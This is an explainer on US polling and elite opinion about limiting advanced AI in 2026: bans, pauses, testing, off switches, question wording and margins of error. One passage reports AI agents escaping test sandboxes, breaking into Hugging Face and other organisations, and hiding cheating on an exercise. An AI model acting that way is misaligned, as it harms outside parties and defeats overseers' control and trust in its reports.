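# Public and elite opinion on limiting advanced AI across political divides

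## What is being limited, who is being asked, and the terms used

The debate about limiting advanced AI concerns the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and their successors. The broader debate about AI also covers hiring software, school essays and self-driving trucks. In the United States, majorities of both Democratic and Republican voters tell pollsters that they want limits on the most capable systems. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, once Barack Obama's national security adviser, have signed the same call for limits. The federal government has so far relied mainly on voluntary agreements with AI companies. Survey methods and politics both affect how the many people who hold this opinion privately come to recognise that others share it, and how it then changes the law.

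A limit, in this context, is any binding restriction on AI development. A promise that a company can withdraw does not count.

Superintelligence usually means AI that outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks, but pollsters and legislators define it differently. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont has described it as an artificial mind smarter than any human and able to operate beyond human control, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. A system that outperformed every human expert but still reliably obeyed its operators might not meet his definition, though it would meet the usual one.

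On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The change covers official documents and communications, Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. In later federal documents, "super intelligence" may therefore mean an ordinary chatbot, while in a poll about banning superintelligence the word means something far more powerful. Some respondents who have heard the president use the new name will probably not distinguish the two meanings.

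### From disclosure to a ban

Proposed limits form a rough ladder, from rules that leave development untouched to rules that would stop it.

| Limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | An employer must tell job applicants when AI evaluates them. |
| Required safety tests | A developer must let government experts test a new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. |
| Licensing by an agency | A developer needs an agency's permission to build or sell a model, much as a drug maker needs approval for a new medicine. |
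| Pause | Every developer must stop building more capable systems for a set time, or until certain conditions hold. |
| Ban on superintelligence | Nobody may build AI that outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks. |

Disclosure is barely a limit on advanced AI, since a company can usually comply without changing anything it builds. It is also the measure people agree on most readily. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 76% of Americans said employers should disclose when AI evaluates workers or applicants, 77% wanted the same of schools, and fewer than 6% disagreed with any such requirement. A smaller share, 59%, supported strict regulation of AI because of its potential risks, while 25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation.

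Whether safety testing counts as a limit depends largely on whether it is required. In May 2026 Trump cancelled the signing of an order on advanced models, and on 2 June he signed a revised one. It asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most capable models before release, according to Cameron (2026) in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. Accounts of the abandoned version conflict. The Next Web describes an earlier draft with 90 days of mandatory testing, whereas an Associated Press story in Fortune (2026) describes the order that Trump declined to sign as a voluntary collaboration. Some people in the negotiations pushed for mandatory tests, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), and David Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser on AI, secured the voluntary framework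 and the shorter window. Companies can decline to take part, so the signed order imposes no limit in the sense defined above.

Survey questions can be unclear on the same point. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, which commissions polls on AI policy, told respondents that the federal government "has been working with" major companies to test models for their usefulness in cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks (AIPI, 2026). Approval of that cooperation would not by itself show whether a respondent wants to make it mandatory for companies.

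The strictest proposals can't be clearly ranked by severity. A pause would temporarily halt work now under way at every leading company. A ban on superintelligence would be permanent but, if superintelligence is defined narrowly, would not affect today's products. Senator Sanders has asked for both an immediate pause on advanced AI development and a permanent ban on superintelligence, though a voter could easily accept one and reject the other.

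Whether people support regulating AI depends on the limit proposed, and many of the best-known figures come from questions that don't specify one. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that in December 2025, 8 in 10 registered voters favoured a careful approach to developing AI, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Voters agreed little on who should regulate it. In a poll published in October 2026 by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About 8 in 10 called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

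A person can give all those answers about pace and aims and still oppose a licence, a pause and a ban, for instance because she doubts that officials would run such a scheme well. In Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, 6 in 10 registered voters felt that the use of AI was moving too quickly, and 63% lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate it properly. CBS News likewise found most Americans sceptical that government policy would ensure appropriate use of the technology.

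Support for a rule depends on its purpose as well as its severity. Republicans and Democrats both support regulation for economic stability and public safety, according to Ipsos' *What Americans agree on about AI*, but Americans divide more over rules that involve older partisan disputes, such as discrimination and the environment. Required tests for help with bioweapons and for racial bias are at the same level of the ladder, but there is no reason to expect voters in the two parties to treat them alike.

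### What people think, what they say, and what they believe others think

A Republican state legislator might privately welcome a pause on advanced AI, say at a party meeting that America must outrun China, and assume that nearly all her colleagues oppose a pause. Her private view, public statement and second-order belief (a belief about what other people think) are separate, and each is weak evidence for the others.

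Researchers need different methods to measure private views, public statements and second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about what other people think. An anonymous online survey comes fairly close to private views because nobody the respondent needs to impress is watching. Respondents may still be forming an opinion on the spot, about a subject they had not considered before. Speeches, votes and signatures on open letters are public statements, and people make them with party leaders, donors, employers and audiences in mind. To measure second-order beliefs, pollsters have to ask about them directly, with a question such as "What share of Republicans do you think favour a pause?"

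Elites are people who hold power or whose statements reach many others (officeholders, party and media figures, religious leaders, leading AI researchers). Few of them fill in anonymous questionnaires, so the evidence on their views consists mostly of public statements, while the evidence on ordinary voters consists mostly of private answers. Some of the difference between a poll of voters and a list of senators' speeches may therefore come from what senators feel free to say.

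Second-order beliefs are people's beliefs about what others believe. If 70% of a group favours a limit, those people may not know they are a majority. Social scientists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group hold a view and most of them wrongly believe that few others do. They may then keep as quiet about their view as they would if few others shared it.

### How pollsters choose people and what the margin of error covers

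Pollsters draw a probability sample at random from a list covering nearly the whole population, such as a list of home addresses. Almost everyone then has a known chance of selection, and volunteers cannot add themselves. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,320 American adults from an online panel of this kind in June and July 2026.

An opt-in panel is a pool of people who volunteered to take surveys. YouGov, for example, selected 1,559 adult citizens from its opt-in panel for a poll in July 2026, aiming for a group that resembled the population. Such polls are common because they are quick and cheap.

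Both kinds of pollster weight their data. If young men make up 12% of the population but only 8% of respondents, the pollster counts each young man's answer one and a half times. AP-NORC, a polling centre run jointly by the Associated Press and NORC, draws its weighting figures from a large government household survey and from turnout and vote choice in the 2024 presidential election, according to its *July 2026 Methodology* (2026). Weighting can correct for traits the pollster has measured but cannot be relied on to correct for others. This is a particular worry for opt-in polls about AI, because people who sign up to answer questions online may be more at ease with technology than people of the same age, schooling and party who do not.

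The margin of error describes how far a poll result is likely to be from the true figure just because the pollster questioned a sample instead of everyone. At the usual 95% confidence level, about 19 samples in 20 would give a result within that margin of the true figure. For a simple random sample of *n* people and a share near one half, the margin in percentage points is about 98 divided by the square root of *n*, or 2.9 points for 1,117 people. AP-NORC (2026) gives a larger margin, 3.8 points, for a May 2026 poll of that size because the sample designs and weighting used in real polls add uncertainty.

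The margins of error for subgroups are wider still, and they matter more for this subject. In the same poll, AP-NORC interviewed 412 Republicans, with a margin of 5.9 points, and 486 Democrats, with a margin of 5.8 (both counts include independents who lean towards the party). The party gap is the difference, in percentage points, between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to the same question, so it is subject to the sampling error of both groups. Its margin is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins, or roughly 8 points. In a poll of this size, a party gap of 5 or 6 points may be due to chance alone, and so may its disappearance from one month to the next.

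Opt-in pollsters also publish margins of error, such as the 2.7 points CBS News and YouGov reported for a survey of 2,064 adults on AI. Such a margin is valid only if the weighted volunteers behave like a random sample, and it does not measure how far off the results could be if they don't. In both opt-in and random-sample polls, the margin of error also excludes the effect of a question's wording.

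### The United States in December 2026

Most of the evidence comes from the United States, largely for practical reasons. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American companies, so an act of Congress would directly bind the developers of the strongest public models. American pollsters ask about AI often and routinely report Democrats and Republicans separately, and with two dominant parties the gap is simple to calculate. Britain serves as a comparison. It has more major parties and a government body, the AI Security Institute, that tests advanced models. American percentages cannot be assumed to hold in other countries.

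The Trump administration treats AI as a contest that the country must win. The official website for *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* describes "a race to achieve global dominance". Trump told reporters that he abandoned the May order because the United States was leading China and he did not want to get in the way of that lead. The June order was still a marked change from the administration's earlier hands-off approach. In September the leaders of the main AI companies signed an accord with Trump at the White House, also voluntary, according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). At the event, the vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. In the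 October AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, though few thought that either party had an advantage on the issue.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. They took at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats and, by an Associated Press estimate, about 255 of the 435 House seats, according to Mesa (2026), in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*. The winners range from democratic socialists to moderates who took Senate seats in states that Trump had carried. The new Congress meets in January 2027, and President Trump keeps his veto. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, and Democrats would be about 35 votes short in the House and up to 13 short in the Senate. Any new federal law limiting AI before 2029 therefore needs either Trump's acquiescence or a substantial number of Republican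 votes.

An incident that year also gave the public a concrete example of what "loss of control" could mean. According to Anthropic's summary, OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. More than a thousand AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) took part, according to Axios. They were looking for the answers to an exercise their operators had set, and they tried to hide the cheating. Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* that OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident".

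Anthropic then searched more than 141,000 of its test runs and found three cases in which its models had hacked into outside organisations (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). Those intrusions had gone undetected earlier in the year, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In early August, OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed further escapes (Constantin, 2026, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*).

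People drew opposite lessons from the Hugging Face break-in. Senator Sanders cited it when he called for a pause and a ban. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said it proved the need for openness and for giving every defender broad access to AI.

It is hard to say how far the incidents moved public opinion. Rutgers found that the share of Americans who say they are angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, but that interval is too long to attribute the rise to events in July. The Fox News poll that found a large majority for careful development was taken seven months before the disclosures. The Annenberg survey is a better baseline because its interviews ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI's announcement.

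## Voters on a ban or a pause, and how question wording moves the figure

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September poll, found that the American public wants to slow AI development but not halt it. In another poll that month, 68% of likely voters supported a bill to pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence. Both findings can be accurate, because answers depend heavily on what the pollster describes and what other options respondents have.

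### Polls on the severest limits

*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) is a large survey from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that led a 2023 open letter asking for a pause on the most powerful models. Bryson Gillette, a public-affairs firm, interviewed 2,000 adults online for the survey between 29 September and 5 October 2025.

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels about several versions of a ban, and its *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording. Common Dreams reported that Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the bill that Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September. At the end of September, Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters and defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at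 nearly everything, according to *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026).

| Poll | Position | Share taking it |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | Superhuman AI should wait until it is proved safe and controllable, or never be developed | 64% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban on more powerful AI, rather than no regulation | 63% |
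| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same temporary ban, rather than mandatory safety guardrails | 21% |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Support for a bill with a temporary pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% |
| Bryson Gillette, September 2026 | Opposition to companies building superintelligent AI | 58% |

The five figures don't support the claim that "about six in ten Americans" want a ban. Four of them lie within 10 points of each other, but the fifth falls outside that range, even though it comes from the same 1,007 people as the 63% and concerns the same ban.

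### The alternative on offer

The AI Policy Institute asked voters about a ban that would make it illegal "for the time being" to build AI systems more powerful than today's, until research had proved them safe. In one question, the alternative was no regulation, with users bearing all responsibility for illegal activity. In another, the alternative was to require companies to build in safeguards against extreme risks, such as AI helping to make bioweapons or escaping human control. Support for the ban was 42 points lower when the alternative was required safeguards.

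About a fifth of these voters therefore preferred a ban to strict rules. Another two fifths or so would choose a ban only if the alternative was no regulation. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) interprets the result similarly, as opposition to leaving the field unregulated more than support for a ban. This concession is notable because the organisation's headline findings favour regulation.

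The institute ran the same comparison for local data centres, the large buildings full of computers that AI companies rely on. A local ban drew 57% support when the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, and 38% when the alternative was data centres with guardrails. Offering guardrails therefore reduced support for the ban by a third, compared with two thirds for the ban on more powerful AI. Opposition to data centres may be firmer because people can picture one near their home, with its noise and demand for electricity, while the more powerful AI does not exist yet.

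The Searchlight Institute, a Democratic-aligned think tank, obtained a very different result from a seemingly similar choice. When it asked respondents to choose between a ban and no regulation, 30% chose a ban, 34% chose no regulation and 36% were unsure. When it offered continued progress with safety tests, 62% preferred that, close to the 66% who chose the moderate course over a ban in the AI Policy Institute's poll.

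The AI Policy Institute's questionnaire probably pushed respondents towards the ban. The ban it described was temporary and came with a way out, so supporting it was a smaller commitment. It said that under no regulation, producers would face no additional rules, which would not appeal to anyone who distrusts producers. In the published order, the question also followed 16 others on AI, three of which mentioned bioweapons. Having just read about weapons and cyberattacks likely put respondents in a different frame of mind than if they had been asked about a ban first.

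### Conditions, bundles and missing costs

The Future of Life Institute's figure of 64% against developing superhuman AI "until it is proved safe" combines two groups. According to the full report, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 30% of adults thought superhuman AI should never be developed. The remaining 34% or so would drop their objection once somebody had shown that it could be controlled, but they may disagree widely about when, or whether, that could happen. One may expect OpenAI to supply the proof next year, while another doubts that anyone ever could. A law would have to name a standard of proof and someone to judge it, and 64% support for the general condition is weak evidence of support for any particular version.

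Answers also depend on how powerful a system the pollster describes. When the same adults were asked about "expert-level AI", which would work as well as skilled professionals across many fields, only 17% said that it should never be developed, and 40% wanted it held back until it was proved safe. Nearly twice as many wanted a permanent stop when the question described AI that surpasses experts.

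Bryson Gillette's 2026 question set no such condition, and fewer people took the restrictive side. But some voters who oppose what companies do may be unwilling to ask the government to forbid it because they distrust federal regulators. The drop from 64% to 58% between the firm's two surveys is therefore not evidence that opinion softened. The questions differed, and the 2025 survey covered all adults while the 2026 survey covered registered voters.

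The Data for Progress question combined two measures. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI only until a federal regulator had written safety rules, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Voters who wanted only the pause had to accept or reject both, so presumably some said yes to get the pause and others said no to avoid the ban. The 68% figure measures support for the combination, which is useful when Congress is considering exactly that combination, but it doesn't measure support for either part alone.

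People also tend to like a bill more when they hear what it is meant to achieve than when they hear what its downsides might be. For a pause, these could include delayed medicines, lost investment or a lead for another country. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, three statements about keeping AI under human control, presented without an opposing argument, drew between 82% and 86% agreement. Proposals presented with both a supporter's and a critic's case drew between 55% and 71%. The proposals were different, so the missing arguments explain only part of the gap, but anyone reading a figure above 80% should check whether respondents heard the other side.

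### Agreement, uncertainty and the middle option

Some people agree with almost any statement, out of politeness or to finish sooner. Survey researchers call this acquiescence, and it inflates support for whatever position the statement takes. In a University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey, agreeing with the statements meant expressing hostility to AI. Even so, 49.5% of Americans disagreed that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits, and 46.2% disagreed that humanity should not have the power to create it. Acquiescence alone is therefore unlikely to explain an 82% result. The Wisconsin answers also show that support for stopping superintelligence does not come from a general belief that AI is wrong.

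Contradictory answers do appear elsewhere. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, people rated several approaches to AI development one at a time. Among those who worked in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development, but even more supported heavily regulated development. At least a few people must have supported both, which they couldn't have done if they had been made to choose one.

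Forced-choice questions can also hide uncertainty when they leave no room for doubt. In the 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77% of Americans wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, and 23% wanted them to develop it quickly, even with mistakes, according to Axios' *Americans to business* (2025). Those shares add up to 100%, so nobody is recorded as unsure, though plenty of people surely are.

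Offering "not sure" as an answer to a question about the pace of AI seems to draw people mainly from those who would otherwise say the pace is about right or too slow. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 63% answered "too quickly", 19% "about the right pace", 2% "too slowly" and 16% "not sure". In the AP-NORC poll that Ortutay and Sanders reported in October, almost the same share, 64%, said too fast, but more people were content with the pace or wanted it quicker, and almost nobody gave no opinion. Months of AI news separated the two polls, so the comparison is only suggestive.

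Offering a middle option can have a much larger effect. In the summer of 2023, YouGov asked 1,001 people for the AI Policy Institute whether to slow AI down or speed it up, and 72% chose to slow it down while 8% chose to speed it up, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). Public First, a polling company, also offered the option of continuing at around the same pace. In its survey, 39% chose that option, 33% wanted slower development and 11% wanted faster, as the research group AI Impacts recorded. Read separately, the two polls would lead to opposite conclusions about whether most Americans wanted a slowdown.

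### Who writes the question

Most polls on a ban come from organisations that want limits on AI or work with people who do. People with a stake in the answers therefore chose the wording of the questions, though this does not make the figures false.

Before asking for views on superhuman AI, the Future of Life Institute told respondents that companies including Meta and OpenAI intended to build it, and that many researchers thought the step up from expert-level AI could take months or even weeks. It also told them that supporters expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks. The Program for Public Consultation (2025), a University of Maryland group that briefs people before polling them, described fears about AI more calmly. It called some of them "long term or hypothetical" and gave examples such as criminals using AI to take down energy grids. Both descriptions are defensible,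 but a respondent who had read about a change that might take weeks would probably feel more urgency than one who had read about a hypothetical danger.

Respondents do not always notice a sponsor's leanings, or may mistake them. The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank concerned with marriage and family life, considered whether its survey had seemed biased against AI companies. In *The Artificial Politics of AI* (2026), it reports that respondents, if anything, suspected a bias in favour of AI. People who misread the sponsor in this way can hardly correct for its wording.

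### Whether voters hold these opinions at all

Someone who has never considered whether superintelligence should be legal will usually answer a question about it anyway. Political scientists call an answer made up on the spot a non-attitude. The idea goes back to Philip Converse, who in the 1960s studied Americans interviewed several times over four years. Many changed sides on the same question, in a pattern that looked close to random.

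A steady national total can hide this. Suppose that 20% of people firmly favour a ban and the other 80% answer yes or no at random. About half of that 80% will say yes, so every poll will show about 60% in favour of a ban, though only a third of those supporters firmly favour one.

Interviewing the same people twice reveals who answers at random, because their answers change. The closest evidence on AI comes from repeated polling about deepfakes, which are realistic fake images and recordings made with AI. The University of Maryland found that support for two deepfake rules had moved by no more than a few points since 2024, when it stood at 84% and 83%. In the later survey, 80% wanted publicly shared deepfakes labelled, including 83% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats. Random answers can account for much less of the support at 80% than at 60%. But national totals don't show how many individuals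 changed their minds, and a faked video of a politician is far easier to picture than a superintelligence.

Counter-arguments are another test, since people should easily abandon a made-up opinion when someone disputes it. The Program for Public Consultation gave 3,610 registered voters detailed briefings with arguments for and against each AI proposal, which experts on both sides had reviewed. More than eight in ten Republicans and Democrats still supported each of the three deepfake measures. For the pace of AI, the 2023 polls allow only a rougher comparison. When Data for Progress presented a message for slowing AI and one against, 56% agreed with the first and 35% with the second, according to AI Impacts. The margin was much narrower than YouGov's 72% to 8%, but a majority still favored slowing down.

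In a split-sample test, the pollster divides respondents at random and gives each group a different wording. If the wordings mean the same thing but the answers differ, many respondents had no settled view. The AI Policy Institute's two ban questions are not such a test, because every respondent seems to have answered both and the choices differed in substance. Someone can consistently prefer a ban to nothing and guardrails to a ban, so a 42-point fall can come entirely from people with settled views.

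In 2023, the AI Policy Institute asked about slowing AI in two versions of a question, one short and one more detailed. According to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, 72% chose slowing down in both, while the share that preferred speeding up rose from 8% in the short version to 15% in the detailed one. The extra detail persuaded some undecided people to favor faster development but did not shrink the majority for slowing down, as it might have if most of that majority had been guessing.

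Other results look more like guesswork or misread questions. In three surveys listed by AI Impacts, 6%, 10% and 22% of respondents agreed that AI was already smarter than humans, a spread too wide to reflect a settled public belief. In 2025, Bryson Gillette asked whether various risks of superhuman AI were good or bad reasons not to develop it. 66% called the potential extinction of humanity a good reason, and 23% called it a bad one. It is hard to believe that so many adults consider extinction a poor argument against building something. Many of them probably meant that extinction would be bad and missed the "not" in the question.

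If voters' fear of AI is deeply held, it is also hard to explain why so few make AI a priority. The Argument, an online magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026) reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, and 6% put AI among their top two issues. Because 25% of voters thought extinction likely without ranking AI that high, only about 2% did both. By that arithmetic, about 7% of the people who expect extinction name AI as a top issue, compared with between 5% and 6% of everyone else, so expecting extinction barely changes what a voter asks politicians to work on. People may discount a disaster they think is far off or beyond a politician's power to prevent, but some of the 27% probably chose that answer without much conviction.

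In the Future of Life Institute's survey, Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what AI can already do. Among high scorers, 72% thought superhuman AI should wait for proof of safety or never be developed, compared with 49% of low scorers. This suggests that ignorance doesn't explain the support, but the link between knowledge and caution is partly built into the test. It included questions on whether AI can deceive people and whether it can act to avoid being shut down, and anyone who had read warnings about AI would score well on those. People who worked in technology or claimed advanced knowledge of AI were more common among those content with development on current terms.

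Voters' dislike of AI seems real even where their opinions on policy are weak. In the Institute for Family Studies' survey, 36% of voters chose "a big threat" to describe AI and 35% chose "concerning", while only 8% chose "exciting". The institute wrote that many Americans "hate AI with a visceral passion" that is hard to capture with multiple-choice answers. A voter can feel that strongly without knowing whether she prefers a pause, a licence or a ban. Her sincere answer would then depend on which of them the pollster mentioned.

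### How the figures have moved since 2023

The public had known ChatGPT for less than a year when the 2023 polls were taken, and those polls are now out of date. The clearest change since then is in views about the pace of AI development. In the 2023 AIMS survey of American attitudes to AI, 49% thought development was too fast, 30% thought the pace was fine, 2.5% thought it was too slow and 19% were uncertain. Pew's February 2026 poll is a fair comparison because it also let people say they were unsure, though the wording was not identical. In that poll, the share saying development was too fast was 14 points higher. The unsure share was only slightly lower, so most of the increase seems to have come from a fall in the share who thought the pace was fine. The poll was taken before the model escapes that AI companies disclosed in the summer of 2026.

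Opinion on stopping AI shows much less sign of change. In 2023, between 51% and 61% of adults supported a pause on AI research, depending on the survey and its wording, and between 19% and 25% opposed one. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute found 64% support for an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it was proved safe. That is slightly above the 2023 range, but the question included a condition that most people would find reassuring. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* reported on an earlier YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, in which support for regulation to prevent superintelligence was well within the range of the 2025 and 2026 results, at 63%. Nobody has repeated one ban question with the same wording across these years, so a modest rise or fall would not show up.

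### What Democrats and Republicans would accept

Party figures exist for two of the proposals. Data for Progress found that 72% of Democrats, 70% of independents and third-party voters and 63% of Republicans supported the Sanders-Casar bill. If each party made up about a third of the sample, the 9-point gap between Democrats and Republicans has a margin of error of roughly 7 points, so it is probably real but could be quite small. Two progressives sponsored the bill, but it is unclear how many of the Republicans who supported it knew that.

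The AI Policy Institute's forced choices show how firm the support is.

| Group | Chose a temporary ban over no regulation | Chose a temporary ban over guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 73% | 26% |
| Republicans | 56% | 18% |
| Independents | 60% | 19% |

The sample included about 350 Democrats and 340 Republicans, so chance is an unlikely explanation only for party gaps of roughly 10 points or more. The 17-point gap in the middle column is large enough to suggest that Democrats are readier to accept a ban when the alternative is no regulation. 24% of Republicans would choose no regulation, compared with 11% of Democrats. The 8-point gap in the last column may be partly or wholly due to chance.

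Majorities in both parties will accept a ban or a long pause if they believe that the alternative is to leave companies alone. Searchlight found an even split, so these majorities may disappear under another wording, especially among Republicans, where the majority is only 56%. When strict safety rules are also an option, only about a quarter of Democrats and fewer than a fifth of Republicans still prefer the ban. Probably only a minority in each party supports a permanent and unconditional ban on superintelligence. Only 30% of all adults told Bryson Gillette in 2025 that superhuman AI should never be developed, and the larger group that opposed building it under current conditions was ideologically similar to the country as a whole. A Republican senator who voted for the Sanders-Casar bill could fairly cite the 63% of her party's voters who back it, but she could not claim that most of them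 would choose a ban over binding safety rules.

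## Limits short of a ban that both parties' voters support

Most of the safety rules that pollsters asked Americans about in 2026 had majority support in both parties, usually at similar levels. Democrats and Republicans were further apart on whether AI needs more regulation in general, and further still on whether it is developing too fast.

The AI Policy Institute asked voters about tests, reviews and an off switch in the same June survey that offered them a choice between a ban and safeguards. That month the polling firm Verasight asked 1,690 adults about disclosure, independent review and a government power to block releases (*What do Americans from both parties agree on?*, 2026). The Program for Public Consultation's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers opinion on creating a new federal agency.

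Five other polls asked broader questions. Vanderbilt University ran the earliest, in February, according to Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations*. The other four date from the last weeks before the midterms. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a poll by AP-NORC, and *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (International Business Times, 2026) covers one by Reuters and Ipsos. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, published its poll in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) reports one by the University of Southern California (USC).

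| Measure or opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap | Pollster | Interviews | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety tests before release | 72% | 72% | 0 | AI Policy Institute | June 2026 | Likely voters, opt-in panels |
| Required government review, rather than voluntary | 70% | 62% | 8 | AI Policy Institute | June 2026 | Likely voters, opt-in panels |
| Independent review of the most powerful models | 91% | 87% | 4 | Verasight | June 2026 | Adults, part random and part online recruitment |
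| Public disclosure of safety-test results | 90% | 88% | 2 | Verasight | June 2026 | Adults, part random and part online recruitment |
| Government power to block a risky release | 83% | 80% | 3 | Verasight | June 2026 | Adults, part random and part online recruitment |
| A guaranteed off switch | 88% | 83% | 5 | AI Policy Institute | June 2026 | Likely voters, opt-in panels |
| A new federal agency for AI | 85% | 79% | 6 | Program for Public Consultation | February 2026 | Adults, opt-in panels |
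| AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | 22 | AP-NORC | September 2026 | Adults, probability sample |
| AI should be regulated | 56% | 61% | −5 | Vanderbilt | February 2026 | Adults |
| More regulation of AI | 74% | 61% | 13 | Navigator Research | October 2026 | National survey |
| Stricter government regulation | 80% | 61% | 19 | Reuters/Ipsos | October 2026 | Registered voters |
| The government does too little to regulate AI | 86% | 68% | 18 | USC | October 2026 | Adults, probability sample |

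A minus sign means that more Republicans than Democrats agreed.

### Tests, reviews and disclosure

Verasight found the highest support, and its questions were also the easiest to agree with. Its *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 55% of adults were strongly in favour of disclosure, 34% were in favour and 11% were opposed. Those shares add up to 100%, so respondents apparently could not say that they were unsure. The AI Policy Institute gave respondents that option, along with arguments for and against mandatory testing, and 71% supported it.

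Letting the government block a release is a much stricter limit than requiring disclosure, yet it drew only about 8 points less support. Verasight asked about a system "found to pose a risk", without saying who would make the finding or how serious the risk had to be. Any powerful model poses some risk, so respondents could have said yes while wanting very different laws. Some may have imagined a model that could help build a bioweapon, and others a model that sometimes gives bad medical advice.

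The AI Policy Institute asked in six ways about government testing or review of AI before release. Support was above 55% in both parties every time, but Democrats were more supportive in some versions and Republicans in others.

| How the question described testing or review | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Government experts test models for national-security risks, as they already do with companies' cooperation | 56% | 65% |
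| A formal review process that White House officials are considering | 64% | 66% |
| A bill in Congress that would require safety tests | 72% | 72% |
| Required review, rather than voluntary review | 70% | 62% |
| Review for serious risks, rather than helping companies to develop AI quickly | 74% | 62% |
| Review like that for new drugs, rather than relying mostly on companies' own tests | 76% | 64% |

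Republicans were more favourable than Democrats when the question stressed national security and described work the Trump administration was already doing, while Democrats were more favourable when the alternative was to trust companies. Only 5% of Democrats in this sample approved of Trump's performance as president, so some may have objected more to who would test the models than to the tests themselves. With about 350 people in each party, only the two 12-point gaps are clearly larger than chance would produce. But the same respondents produced the swing from 9 points one way to 12 points the other, so it is hard to attribute to an unusual sample.

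The institute's published tables include party gaps wider than 11 points, including the two 12-point gaps on review, although its report states that the widest gap in the study was 11 points, on export controls. Republican support was 62% for required review and 61% for government-led safety standards, but a heading in the report says every oversight measure tested "clears 65%" among Republicans. The heading is accurate for the eight measures listed under it. These errors are small and don't change which measures have majority support, but they all make the parties look more alike than the data do.

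### The off switch, and how much a 5-point gap can show

The off-switch item had one of the highest levels of support in the AI Policy Institute's survey. Among Democrats, 88% agreed that "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems," as did 83% of Republicans. Testing whether this 5-point gap reflects a real difference between the parties requires the sample sizes, which the institute's *AI Crosstabs* lists as 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans.

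For a share *p* among *n* randomly chosen people, the margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The steps are then:

1. For Democrats, *p* is 0.88 and *n* is 362, so the margin is about 3.3 points.
2. For Republicans, *p* is 0.83 and *n* is 339, so the margin is about 4.0 points.
3. The margin on the gap is the square root of 3.3² + 4.0², or about 5.2 points.

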